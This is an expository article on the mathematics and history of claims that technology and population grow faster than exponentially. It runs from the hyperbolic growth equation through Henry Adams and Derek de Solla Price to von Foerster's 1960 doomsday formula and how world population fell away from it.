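# Faster-than-exponential growth in technology: the debate over whether innovation can diverge in finite time

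## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and divergence in finite time

Faster-than-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Since the early twentieth century, historians, physicists and economists have claimed that technology, or the population and economy it supports, has grown in this way. Some of their equations reach infinity at a definite date if carried forward. The best-known example is an equation for world population, published in 1960 by the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, which reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Later writers have applied similar mathematics to economic output, to invention and to machines that improve their own design.

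Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. One was literally infinite progress, which he remarked that few if any writers think plausible. People still dispute whether the evidence supports an equation that diverges or only acceleration for a time. A little calculus shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date.

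### Malthusian growth and the growth equation

The baseline is exponential growth, or growth at a constant percentage rate. The English economist Thomas Malthus observed that the population of the United States had doubled in twenty-five years, which is growth of about 2.8% a year, and took this as the rule for any unrestrained population. He did not expect such growth to last. In the *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that food supply grows only by equal amounts, so scarcity must restrain the population. Later modellers kept only the unrestrained growth, so "Malthusian growth" in this literature means constant percentage growth and does not imply famine. The label for anything faster comes from the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001), who wrote in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* that population and output had grown "in a super-Malthusian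 mode" for most of known history.

One formula covers both kinds. Let y be the size of whatever is growing, and dy/dt the amount it gains per year at a given moment. The economist David Roodman, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the equation as

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, g = s·y^B. The constant s scales the growth rate, and the scale exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. When y is 1% larger, the growth rate is about B% higher. Doubling the size doubles the growth rate if B is 1 and leaves it unchanged if B is 0.

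When B = 0, the equation becomes dy/dt = s·y. Dividing by y and integrating gives ln y = ln y₀ + s·t, where y₀ is the starting size. Hence y = y₀·e^(s·t), which is exponential growth and stays finite at every date.

For B above 0 the method is the same, and Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, set it as a student exercise. Move everything containing y to one side:

y^(−(1+B)) dy = s dt

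Integrate both sides, with C as the constant of integration:

−(1/B)·y^(−B) = s·t + C

At t = 0 the size is y₀, so C = −(1/B)·y₀^(−B). Put that in and multiply through by −B:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

The right-hand side starts above zero and falls by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero, and it does so at the critical time

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

The left-hand side is 1 divided by y^B, which can fall to zero only if y grows without limit. Solving for y gives

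y = [s·B·(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

and this is hyperbolic growth. The exponential formula holds for all time, whereas this one, as Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, stress, has no solution beyond t_c.

The straight-line fall is also the easiest way to recognise hyperbolic growth in data. When B = 1, a plot of 1/y against time is a straight line that reaches zero at the critical date, and any departure from the hyperbola appears as a bend. On an ordinary graph, a hyperbola and an exponential both curve steeply upward, so they are harder to tell apart. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, borrows the 1/y plot from the physics of phase transitions and applies it to population.

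A useful rule follows from the solution. Since y^(−B) = s·B·(t_c − t), and since the current growth rate g is s·y^B,

time left = t_c − t = 1 / (B × g)

With B = 1 and current growth of 2% a year, the divergence is 50 years away. With B = 0.5 it is 100 years away, and with B = 0.01 it is 5,000. As Johansen and Sornette note, any positive power of size is enough to produce a divergence, but a small one may put the date too far away to matter in practice. Events can also change the date. If B is 1 and a plague halves the population, the growth rate halves and the time left doubles.

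The rule also helps expose careless forecasts. Under the equation, the growth rate must double each time the remaining time halves. If it stays at 2%, the rule gives 50 years until divergence both today and a decade from now, so the predicted date keeps moving later and the quantity never diverges.

### Three laws that start alike

Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and at first grow 2% a year, compounding continuously. The exponential quantity keeps growing at that rate, so y = e^(0.02t). The double-exponential quantity has a growth rate that itself grows 2% a year, so y = e^(e^(0.02t) − 1). The hyperbolic quantity, with B = 1, has a growth rate that is always 2% times its size, so y = 1/(1 − 0.02t).

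| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 | 595 | no value |

Only one of the two faster laws diverges in finite time, but after ten years they differ by about 0.2%. No historical series is accurate enough to tell them apart at that stage.

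The doubling times show why. The exponential quantity doubles every 34.7 years. The hyperbolic one takes 25 years to double, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. These times add up to exactly 50 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The double-exponential quantity takes about 26 years to double, then 17, then 13. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to have a finite total, because for large n the nth doubling takes roughly 50/n years and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

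The computer scientist Ed Felten used this distinction in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a blog post for Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP. He argued that a literal singularity in machine intelligence would need doubling times that shrink all the way to zero, and that "ordinary" super-exponential growth does not produce a singularity. He added that virtually nothing in nature or society grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that world population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. This is a good objection to Felten's historical claim, but it does not affect his mathematical one, because a quantity's growth rate can rise a thousandfold without the quantity becoming infinite in finite time.

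The same caution applies to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". Sandberg quotes Kurzweil's claim of a "second level" of exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth grows exponentially. Taken literally, this is the double-exponential growth shown in the table, which is finite in every year.

Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states an exact test for divergence in finite time that applies to any equation of the form dy/dt = F(y), in which growth is positive and depends only on present size. The time to infinity is the integral of 1/F(y) from the starting size up to infinity. If the integral is finite, the quantity diverges at that time, and if it is infinite, the quantity stays finite for ever. With F = s·y^(1+B), the integral is y₀^(−B)/(s·B), the critical time found above. The double-exponential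 quantity has a growth rate of 0.02 × (1 + ln y), which rises only as the logarithm of size, and the integral is infinite. If the bracket is squared, the integral is finite, at 50 years. Divergence therefore does not require the growth rate to rise as a power of size, although almost every model in this literature assumes that it does.

Whether the integral is finite depends entirely on how F behaves at arbitrarily large sizes, because the stretch from the starting size to any larger finite size contributes a finite amount. Every observation lies in such a stretch, so no record of past growth, however long, is enough by itself to determine whether a quantity will diverge.

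### What an infinite value can mean

Robert Solow, the economist behind the standard theory of growth, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually, as in exponential growth, and another for it to exceed "any stated bound before Christmas", as hyperbolic growth can (quoted in Roodman, 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*).

A physical quantity cannot diverge in finite time. People need room and food, machines need matter and energy, and the Earth has finite amounts of all of these. Expanding into space would only postpone the limit. Sandberg points out that nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach after a time t grows at most as t³, and anything that needs material must eventually slow to that pace. This also rules out permanent exponential growth, but an exponential equation, unlike a hyperbolic one, gives no date by which it must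 have failed. Knowledge is less obviously bound by resources, but physics still limits the information that a body of given size and energy can hold. The limit is very large, something like 10^43 bits for one kilogram within a radius of one metre, but finite.

Delay also removes the infinity. Models based on calculus treat innovation as a flow of infinitely many tiny steps that spread around the world at once, but real inventions take time to adopt. Roodman argues that such lags are enough to keep a model finite. Even with a lag, though, growth can be enormous. Suppose the hyperbolic quantity in the table updates only once a year, with each year's percentage growth equal to 2% times its size at the start of the year. It reaches about 18 in year 50, when the continuous version becomes infinite, then about 575 in year 55 and a 37-digit number in year 60. Something other than the lag has to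 stop the growth.

Some growth theorists have said that modellers should reject any equation that diverges in finite time. Sandberg describes work which required that a plausible law of knowledge never give infinite knowledge at a finite future date or zero knowledge at a finite past date. For an equation of the form above, only B = 0 meets both conditions, since a positive B violates the first and a negative B violates the second. Sandberg replies that such an abstract model need not hold over infinite time, and that a diverging equation may describe present growth accurately while it remains within its range of validity. He seems right, because the theorists' standard, applied strictly, would also rule out exponential growth of anything made of matter.

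Johansen and Sornette go further and treat the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, as when water boils. They describe singularities as "mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" and give the example of a coin spinning down on a table. In the ideal equations, the coin wobbles faster and faster and completes an infinite number of rotations in a finite time. A real coin speeds up in the same way until air drag and contact with the table take over, and then it stops. The equations are accurate until near the end of the motion, and their singularity correctly indicates that the end is coming.

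Physicists know which forces take over for a spinning coin, and roughly when. Nobody knows this for technology, so the idea of a singularity can be made to fit too many outcomes. Johansen and Sornette interpret the slowdown in population growth since about 1970 as a sign that the transition has already begun. If slower growth counts as evidence for a singularity just as faster growth does, it is hard to say what would count against the idea.

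### Three tests

Three questions can be put to every version of the claim.

If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate should rise with size over the whole record. A series that grew 0.1% a year for a thousand years and 2% a year for the next century has accelerated, but a single jump between two steady rates involves no feedback from size and implies no date of divergence. The most recent data matter most, because an equation that diverges in finite time requires the sharpest acceleration there. A flat growth rate in the last few decades is therefore stronger evidence against divergence than a flat rate in the Middle Ages.

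Past data cannot settle how growth behaves at enormous sizes, so anyone arguing for divergence has to identify a cause that would keep operating near the critical time. Suppose the cause is that more people have more ideas, which help feed more people. In the worked example, the doubling that begins in year 49 takes six months, and no population can bear, raise and educate its inventors that quickly. A mechanism that runs through factories or software might repeat its cycle faster, but it also has a slowest step, which anyone relying on that mechanism has to identify.

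A hyperbolic curve can easily fit past data without predicting new data. When Johansen and Sornette fitted the hyperbolic formula directly to their series, many different solutions matched the data almost equally well, with errors that differed by a few percent at most. A stricter test is to fit the equation to data up to some past date and compare its projection with what happened next, as Roodman does with world output. Moving t_c, the projected date of divergence, later after every miss only refits the curve to known data.

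## Early claims that progress accelerates, 1904 to 1963

The American historian Henry Adams was among the first writers to attach numbers and an end date to the idea that progress speeds up. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), which became a chapter of his autobiography, he chose the power that people got from coal as a single measure of the progress of society as a whole.

### Adams and coal power

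Adams wrote that world coal output doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900 "in the form of utilized power". This measure included improvements in engines, which he estimated had raised the power obtained from each ton three- or fourfold. Six doublings multiply a quantity by 64, so the tonnage must have grown 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years. As a check, Adams noted that a passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower, and halved that figure every ten years to get 234 horsepower for 1835. But he named no actual ship of 1835 for comparison, so the calculation did not test his rate.

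A fixed ten-year doubling is exponential growth, at about 7% a year. To find acceleration, Adams needed growth to have been slower earlier, but he had no figures for the years before 1820, where he admitted "the statistician failed". He proposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, arguing that theory "may assume what it likes" until the experts agree, and then carried the same rate back to 1400 to save trouble. He was probably right that the use of power grew more slowly before 1800, but a slow rate followed by a fast one shows only a single jump in the growth rate, not continuing acceleration.

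Adams then offered a "formula of squares", in which squaring the force acting on one century gives the force acting on the next. He chose it for simplicity and conceded that any other formula would do as well. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so the logarithm of the force doubles every hundred years. This is double-exponential growth, which is faster than any growth in his coal figures but finite at every date.

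Adams forecast that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings would have made the power in use about a thousand times greater than in 1900, but world energy use rose roughly tenfold over the twentieth century. Adams had also mentioned other possible outcomes, including that the human mind might reach its limits of growth like a plant, but he gave most of his attention to the explosive ones.

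### The Rule of Phase and the year 1921

In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", finished in January 1909, Adams tried to turn the formula into a timetable. His brother Brooks published the essay in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* after Adams died. The essay's title refers to the physicist Willard Gibbs's work on how a substance passes between solid, liquid and vapour. Adams believed that human thought also passes through phases, each ending in a sudden change. He put all human history before 1600 into a Religious Phase and the years from 1600 to 1900 into a Mechanical Phase. An Electric Phase and an "Ethereal" Phase were to follow.

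He first compared this movement to the fall of a comet towards the sun under Newton's law of gravitation. The comparison failed because society had sped up far more than a comet does. He wrote that society's power, by any physical measure, was a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800, having doubled ten times. This applied the ten-year doubling of 1904 to the whole century. So he turned to what he called the electric law of squares, under which the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. His sample values were 6, 36 and 1,296. The next value would be 1,296 squared, or 1,679,616, which he described as equivalent to "a straight line to infinity".

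For the lengths of the phases he reversed the rule, so that each phase lasts the square root of the one before:

- The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900.
- The Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300 squared, or 90,000 years.
- The Electric Phase would last √300, which Adams rounded to seventeen and a half years, and end in 1917.
- The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5, roughly four years, so that thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

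Only the 90,000 years could be compared with anything known at the time. Adams noted that few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years for the age of human thought, so his figure was at least of the right order of magnitude. He chose the length of the Mechanical Phase himself, and allowed that a physicist might prefer to wait another fifty or a hundred years before declaring it over. With a further century, the phase lasts 400 years and ends in 2000. The Electric Phase then takes 20 years and the Ethereal Phase about four and a half, which gives his alternative end date of about 2025. He called the difference negligible. The length of the last phase does barely change, but the end date moves by more than a century. Adams also considered ending the Mechanical Phase in 1870, around the time the dynamo came into use, but did not work out that case. The same arithmetic would put the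 end of thought in about 1890, nineteen years before he finished the essay.

A worse problem is that the rule's result depends on the unit of time. Adams counted in years, so he took the square root of 300, which gives about 17 years. If he had counted in decades, he would have taken the square root of 30, which gives about 5.5 decades, or 55 years. The table repeats his calculation in other units.

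| Unit used | Religious Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 1,080,000 years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years (Adams) | 90,000 years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 9,000 years | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2204 |

The rule gives different results depending on whether the historian counts in months or in decades, which a law of nature cannot do. Even in years, it does not produce a divergence, because repeated square roots approach 1. The phases after 1921 would last about 2 years, then 1.4, then 1.2, and eventually almost exactly a year each, so infinitely many of them would take an infinite time. Adams stopped at 1921 because his scheme had no more phases. After the Ethereal Phase, thought would be occupied only with itself, as pure mathematics and metaphysics.

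Both of Adams's end dates have passed, but it is hard to judge whether he was right, because almost any later history would fit one of the two outcomes he allowed. He said that thought might then settle into a long stationary period, of the kind the economist John Stuart Mill had expected, or that it might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of water into vapour. Adams also assumed the law of squares, which is the only source of acceleration in his scheme.

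### Meyer's four dates

The French philosopher François Meyer proposed a "law of evolutionary acceleration" in 1947, covering both living nature and human history. Roodman reports that Meyer's evidence from human history was four dates at which development turned upwards: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between these dates are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each after the first roughly two-fifths as long as the one before.

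Unlike Adams's square roots, gaps that shrink by a constant fraction add up to a finite total, whatever the unit of time. If the pattern continued, the next upswing would come around 2010, the one after it early in the twenty-second century, and infinitely many more would follow before about 2200, which is mathematically a finite-time singularity.

The evidence for Meyer's law is very weak. A law of this kind has three adjustable numbers: the first date, the first gap and the ratio between gaps. Meyer had four dates, so only one was left to test the law. The result also depends on which events count as upswings. If the third were the invention of printing in Europe, around 1450, the second and third gaps would be about 2,000 and 300 years, and the ratio would no longer be constant. A historian who knows recent centuries better than ancient ones will also tend to pick more recent events, and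 this alone makes the gaps shrink. Longer lists of milestones compiled half a century later had the same problem.

Meyer gave dates without sizes, so his data cannot show that the growth rate rises with size. His explanation does not support that claim either. Roodman calls it a "pseudoscientific riff" on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the limit in quantum physics on how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be known. Meyer still held the general idea in 1974, when he described the present as the crest of a wave that had been rising since the origin of life.

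### Hart's S-curves

The American sociologist Hornell Hart had much more data. The economist Spengler (1949) surveyed his work in *Theories of Socioeconomic Growth* and reported that Hart had assembled more than a hundred series that closely followed a logistic curve. They included populations, industrial output, patents, life expectancy, speed records, the length of non-stop flights, the area of empires and the distance at which people could kill one another. Hart thought so many good fits must reflect some law of nature.

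The S-shaped logistic curve rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off at a ceiling. Hart derived it from the way a new practice spreads. Let p be the share of possible adoptions that have already happened. New adoptions come from contact between people who have the practice and people who do not, so the gain in each period is proportional to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.09 when p is 0.1, peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when p is 0.9.

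Dividing the gain by p gives a percentage growth rate proportional to 1 − p, which falls from the start. A logistic therefore grows more slowly than an exponential at every stage, even though the first half of the curve looks like acceleration on an ordinary graph. *Retardation in Growth*, a chapter on industrial production published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, recommends plotting output on a logarithmic scale, where a falling percentage rate appears as a line that bends downwards. The chapter argues that several supposed cases of accelerating industrial growth are, when properly analysed, cases of slowing growth.

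Hart still believed that human power had accelerated throughout history and prehistory, apart from local setbacks. He reconciled this with his S-curves by joining them end to end. He wrote that progress had come through a "series of logistic and Gompertz surges" with higher and higher rates of increase. (A Gompertz curve is an asymmetric S-curve.) Each surge slows as it nears its ceiling, until a basic invention, a discovery, a war or a depression starts a steeper one.

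Long-run growth depends on the timing of the surges. Suppose each surge multiplies human power by ten. If every surge takes a hundred years, the chain grows exponentially. If the first takes a hundred years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the chain diverges after 200 years. The logistic formula describes growth within a surge but doesn't determine when the next one starts, so Hart's hundred good fits were evidence for the S-curves but not for the acceleration between them.

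Spengler made a similar complaint. He thought the joined curves were not a satisfactory basis for long-run prediction, and he objected that Hart had neglected limits, which become more likely to constrain a society as it grows larger relative to its environment. One of Hart's forecasts illustrates the weakness. He thought air power would probably bring much larger areas under a single government, as sea power had, but the European overseas empires broke up over the next two decades.

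### Price's count of science

The sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1923) that invention accelerates because new inventions draw on existing ones, so a larger stock of culture makes inventions more frequent. He aptly likened this process to compound interest, which at a fixed rate produces only exponential growth. For the percentage rate to rise, doubling the stock must more than double the number of inventions per year, which requires a further argument.

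The historian of science Derek de Solla Price looked for the pattern in counts of scientific activity, which he presented in *Science Since Babylon* (1961) and *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). The first scientific journals appeared in 1665. By his count, the number founded reached about ten by the middle of the eighteenth century, a hundred by 1800, a thousand by 1850 and ten thousand by 1900, doubling about every 15 years. He found that scientific manpower and publications in general doubled every 10 years if he counted everything that could pass as science, every 15 years under a stricter definition, and about every 20 years if he counted only work of very high quality.

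The journals' doubling time stayed much the same for two centuries, even as their number rose a thousandfold between 1750 and 1900. In the growth equation, B was therefore close to zero. For science measured by the number of journals, Price's counts are direct evidence against a growth rate that rises with size.

Price also explained why people so easily mistake exponential growth for something faster. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, the number doubles three times in one career, and about seven-eighths of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive at any given time. This was as true in 1800 as in 1960. Each generation of scientists can therefore correctly observe that nearly all science has happened in its own time, even though the growth rate has never changed. Exponential growth is enough to explain Adams's sense that the world had been transformed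 within his lifetime.

Price also did not expect the exponential to last. Scientists were multiplying much faster than the population that supplied and paid for them, and another hundredfold increase would have left more scientists than people. He put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away and concluded that growth must slow and follow an S-curve. He thought science had probably passed the midpoint of that curve in the 1940s or 1950s. But he allowed for "escalation", in which a new S-curve starts as the old one flattens, much as Hart had proposed.

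The argument for a ceiling is sound for the number of scientists, which cannot exceed the population. It is weaker for their discoveries, because counts of journals and staff measure the effort put into science rather than the progress it produces. The date when growth starts to slow is also much less certain than the doubling times. A logistic curve at 1% of its ceiling grows only 1% more slowly than an exponential, for example at 4.95% a year instead of 5%, and no count of journals could detect the difference. Price had to base his ceiling on the size of populations and budgets, because the early part of an S-curve gives almost no indication of its ceiling.

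## The 1960 doomsday equation and what became of it

Price expected science to stop growing because it draws its workers from a finite population. In the same years, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, argued that the population was growing ever faster and would reach infinity in 2026 if the trend continued. They published the argument in *Science* on 4 November 1960 as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Unlike Adams and Meyer, they gave a fitted equation, a margin of error and a date soon enough that many of their readers could live to check it.

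### Why growth might rise with numbers

They started from the exponential law, which a population follows if each person's chances of having a child and of dying stay constant. Biologists usually modify this law to allow for crowding. Animals in a limited space compete for food and are easier prey, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, as in the logistic curve that Hart used. In experiments, fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes had fit that curve reasonably well.

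Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people differed from other creatures because people can communicate. They explained this with game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Creatures that cannot communicate play a game with many players, in which one player's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions, and once a coalition includes everyone, its only opponent is nature. A bigger coalition may cope better with hazards and improve living conditions, so a population's growth rate could rise with its size. Von Foerster's group cited the growth of cities and mass communication as signs that this was happening.

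They made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the number of people and k is a constant that the data must supply. This is the growth equation with B = 1/k. Its solution is

N = K / τ^k

where K is another constant and τ (tau) is the number of years left until the critical date, which they named doomsday.

The argument about coalitions makes it plausible that growth speeds up as population rises, but it does not imply this equation. The benefits of a larger coalition might level off. A growth rate that rose with population towards a ceiling of 3% a year would fit the argument just as well, and the population would then not diverge in finite time. The equation diverges because the three chose a power law, which they proposed "tentatively" and justified by how well it fitted.

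### Twenty-four estimates and three constants

For data they collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, though they left 1958 out of the calculation. Their sources included encyclopaedias, almanacs, a League of Nations yearbook and a United Nations bulletin. They discarded any estimate that looked like a copy of another. They then used least squares, which means choosing the constants that make the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The results were:

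- a critical date of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.50 years
- K = 1.79 × 10^11, plus or minus 0.14 × 10^11
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The typical gap between an estimate and the curve, measured as a root mean square, was about 7%.

B is 1/k, or 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the population. The three had expected growth to depend only weakly on population size, but they found a strong dependence, with each doubling taking about half the time remaining before doomsday. Some natural scientists continued to use this law for decades. In *Binary Population Growth Processes*, the physicist Fowler (1983) still treated the yearly increase in population as proportional to the square of the population, which is the case B = 1.

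Nobody knows the population of the ancient world to within 7%, so the formula's 7% error over two thousand years probably shows that the published estimates agreed with one another better than the evidence behind them justified. For the year 1, the formula gives about 95 million people, whereas most modern estimates lie between about 170 and 300 million.

Later work also shortens the period over which the curve holds. The physicist Yakovenko, in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population at first grew exponentially, with a doubling time of over 1,400 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, of the research institute IIASA near Vienna, says the curve fit extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century, in an interview reported in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*.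 So the evidence for the hyperbola covers roughly three centuries, during which the population grew about fivefold.

The three were confident about extrapolating. They pointed out that doomsday lay only 4% beyond their last data point, because 69 years is a small addition to 1,958. Calendar years are the wrong measure, because on the curve they fitted, the population had doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958 but would have to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

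They also claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Such errors should shrink in any case as the date approaches. As a share of the time left, the errors are about 25% for Charlemagne and Elizabeth and about 14% for Napoleon. The margin of "approximately 10 years" that they gave for 1960 is 15%, no better than Napoleon's.

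### How serious the date was

Any moment from the evening of 12 November 2026 to the morning of the 16th rounds to the fitted value of 2026.87, because a hundredth of a year is more than three and a half days. Von Foerster was born on 13 November 1911, and Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that he chose the 13th, a Friday, partly because it was his birthday. The fit's margin of error was much wider, running from May 2021 to May 2032.

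Even that margin was too narrow. It reflects only the scatter of the estimates around the curve, and is valid only if the hyperbola is the right law and remains so. It does not account for possible changes in people's behavior, which turned out to be the main source of error.

Much of the article is comic. The three ran the formula backwards to find the date of "Adam", when the population was one, and got about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe. They conceded that the formula fails that far back because its assumption about communication no longer makes sense. They also predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". By their formula, even this would happen very late, since one day before doomsday about 62 trillion people would still have roughly two square metres of land each.

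Despite its jokes, the paper made an argument about birth control. Optimists at the time believed technology would always feed a growing population, while pessimists expected famine. Von Foerster and his two colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, because technology had kept pace for a hundred generations, and concluded that people could not rely on hunger to stop the growth. People would have to stop it themselves with a "peoplo-stat", which would control population as a thermostat controls temperature. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Their suggestions included a heavy tax on families with more than two children.

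Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the human population would become infinite in 66 years, and was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that any accelerating population faces. According to iefimerida's *Τελειώνει ο κόσμος στις 13 Νοεμβρίου 2026;* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern has suggested that von Foerster, a former conjuror, built the paper like a stage trick, giving an ordinary scientific article a startling title and an equally startling conclusion.

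The three therefore meant the exact day as a joke and the infinite population as a warning. But they were serious in claiming that population growth had followed this law for two millennia, and they predicted "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations. That prediction can be tested against what happened next.

### The letters in Science and the cap on births

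The article drew enough mail that *Science* printed the letters in two batches, in March and June 1961, and the three authors replied to both. The correspondents included the mathematician Marvin Shinbrot and the Princeton demographer Ansley Coale. Umpleby's bibliography of the dispute, *Papers on World Population*, also lists three cartoons on the subject by Walt Kelly.

Some critics objected that living things rarely keep up even exponential growth for long. Others pointed out that a human pregnancy takes nine months. The second objection rules out the divergence because the length of pregnancy limits how fast a population can grow, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out when that limit takes effect.

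The growth rate of world population is the birth rate minus the death rate, so it cannot exceed the birth rate. The highest national birth rates on record are around 50 a year per 1,000 people, or 5%. In the fitted formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until doomsday, so it reaches 5% about 20 years before that date, early in 2007. From then on, the formula requires a world birth rate above those national records, even if nobody dies.

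A more generous limit on growth only delays the formula's failure. Women between 15 and 49 make up about a quarter of the world's people. If every one of them had a baby every nine months and nobody died, the population would grow by a third in a year. The formula predicts faster growth than that from late 2023. Even this limit is too high, because a population growing so quickly would soon consist mostly of small children.

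Ediev explains why population growth could accelerate for so long and then stop accelerating. The rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling death rates, above all among children. Suppose a country has 40 births a year per 1,000 people, and deaths fall from 39 per 1,000 to 10. Growth rises thirtyfold, from 0.1% a year to 3%, without women having more children. But deaths cannot fall below zero, so at this birth rate growth cannot exceed 4% a year.

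The cap on births means that population cannot diverge in finite time, but it doesn't show that the equation was wrong about the past. In 1960 the world's population was growing at roughly 2% a year, well below any biological limit. Ediev allows that the historical fit may reflect real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge and the knowledge keeps more people alive, an idea that economists later developed. But von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had given no reason why this feedback should continue at growth rates that no population had ever reached.

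The last exchange in *Science* was about terminology. In April 1962, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published a reply titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers generally use "forecast" for a claim about what will happen, and "projection" for a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions about births and deaths, which can be correct even if the population changes differently.

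The 1960 article was partly a projection and partly a forecast. Its subtitle makes an infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years, so read strictly it is a projection that no later census could refute. But the authors attached a margin of error to the date and wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which is how people write forecasts. It would be unfair to mock them because the population did not become infinite in 2026, but it is fair to ask how long it stayed on their curve, because they offered the fit as evidence that the curve described human growth.

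### Thirty years ahead of schedule

The formula's predictions held up for a surprisingly long time, which was embarrassing for its critics. The table compares the fitted formula with United Nations estimates. The formula values are for 1 January and the estimates are for mid-year, but this difference matters little before the curve turns steep.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Population compared with formula |
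|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 36% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |

In July 1975 the mathematician James Serrin returned to the subject in the *Science* note "Is 'Doomsday' on Target?". By then there were nearly half a billion more people than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist at George Washington University, followed in September 1987 with "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The world's population had just passed five billion, which the formula did not predict until late 1989. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), in the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections.

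In "The Scientific Revolution in Demography" (1990), Umpleby compared the quarrel to the scientific revolutions described by the historian Thomas Kuhn, in which a new theory displaces an established one. He argued that demographers explained population by fertility and mortality alone, while the natural scientists also considered people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources. In his view, the demographers assumed stability where the natural scientists observed instability. He also thought the new theory passed a test that physicists apply to their own theories, that a new theory should contain the old one as a special case. Setting B to zero turns the hyperbola back into an exponential.

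By the time he wrote, however, population growth had fallen below the rate the equation required. The population grew about 2.0% a year from 1960 to 1975, compared with the formula's 1.7%, but only 1.8% a year from 1975 to 1990, when the formula required 2.3%. It was still ahead of the formula only because of its earlier lead, which was shrinking. Anyone tracking the growth rate could have seen the failure coming more than a decade before the population fell below the predicted level.

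World population fell below the equation's prediction around the end of 1993, almost exactly halfway between the article and its doomsday. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Willms puts the population still above the prediction at the halfway point in 1994, whereas MacEachern puts it below from about 1993. The disagreement hardly matters, because the gap between population and prediction in those years was around 1%, and estimates of world population are not that accurate.

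The break is clearer in the doubling times. The population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two and another 47 to reach four billion in 1974, by the dates in in.gr's *Η Γη των 10 δισεκατομμυρίων πλησιάζει* (2026). It reached eight billion in 2022, according to United Nations data cited in Son Mühür's *Dünya nüfusu ne kadar oldu?*, so the latest doubling took 48 years. The formula predicts about 95, 47 and 23 years for these three doublings. The second matched the prediction, but the third took about twice as long as predicted and was no faster than the second.

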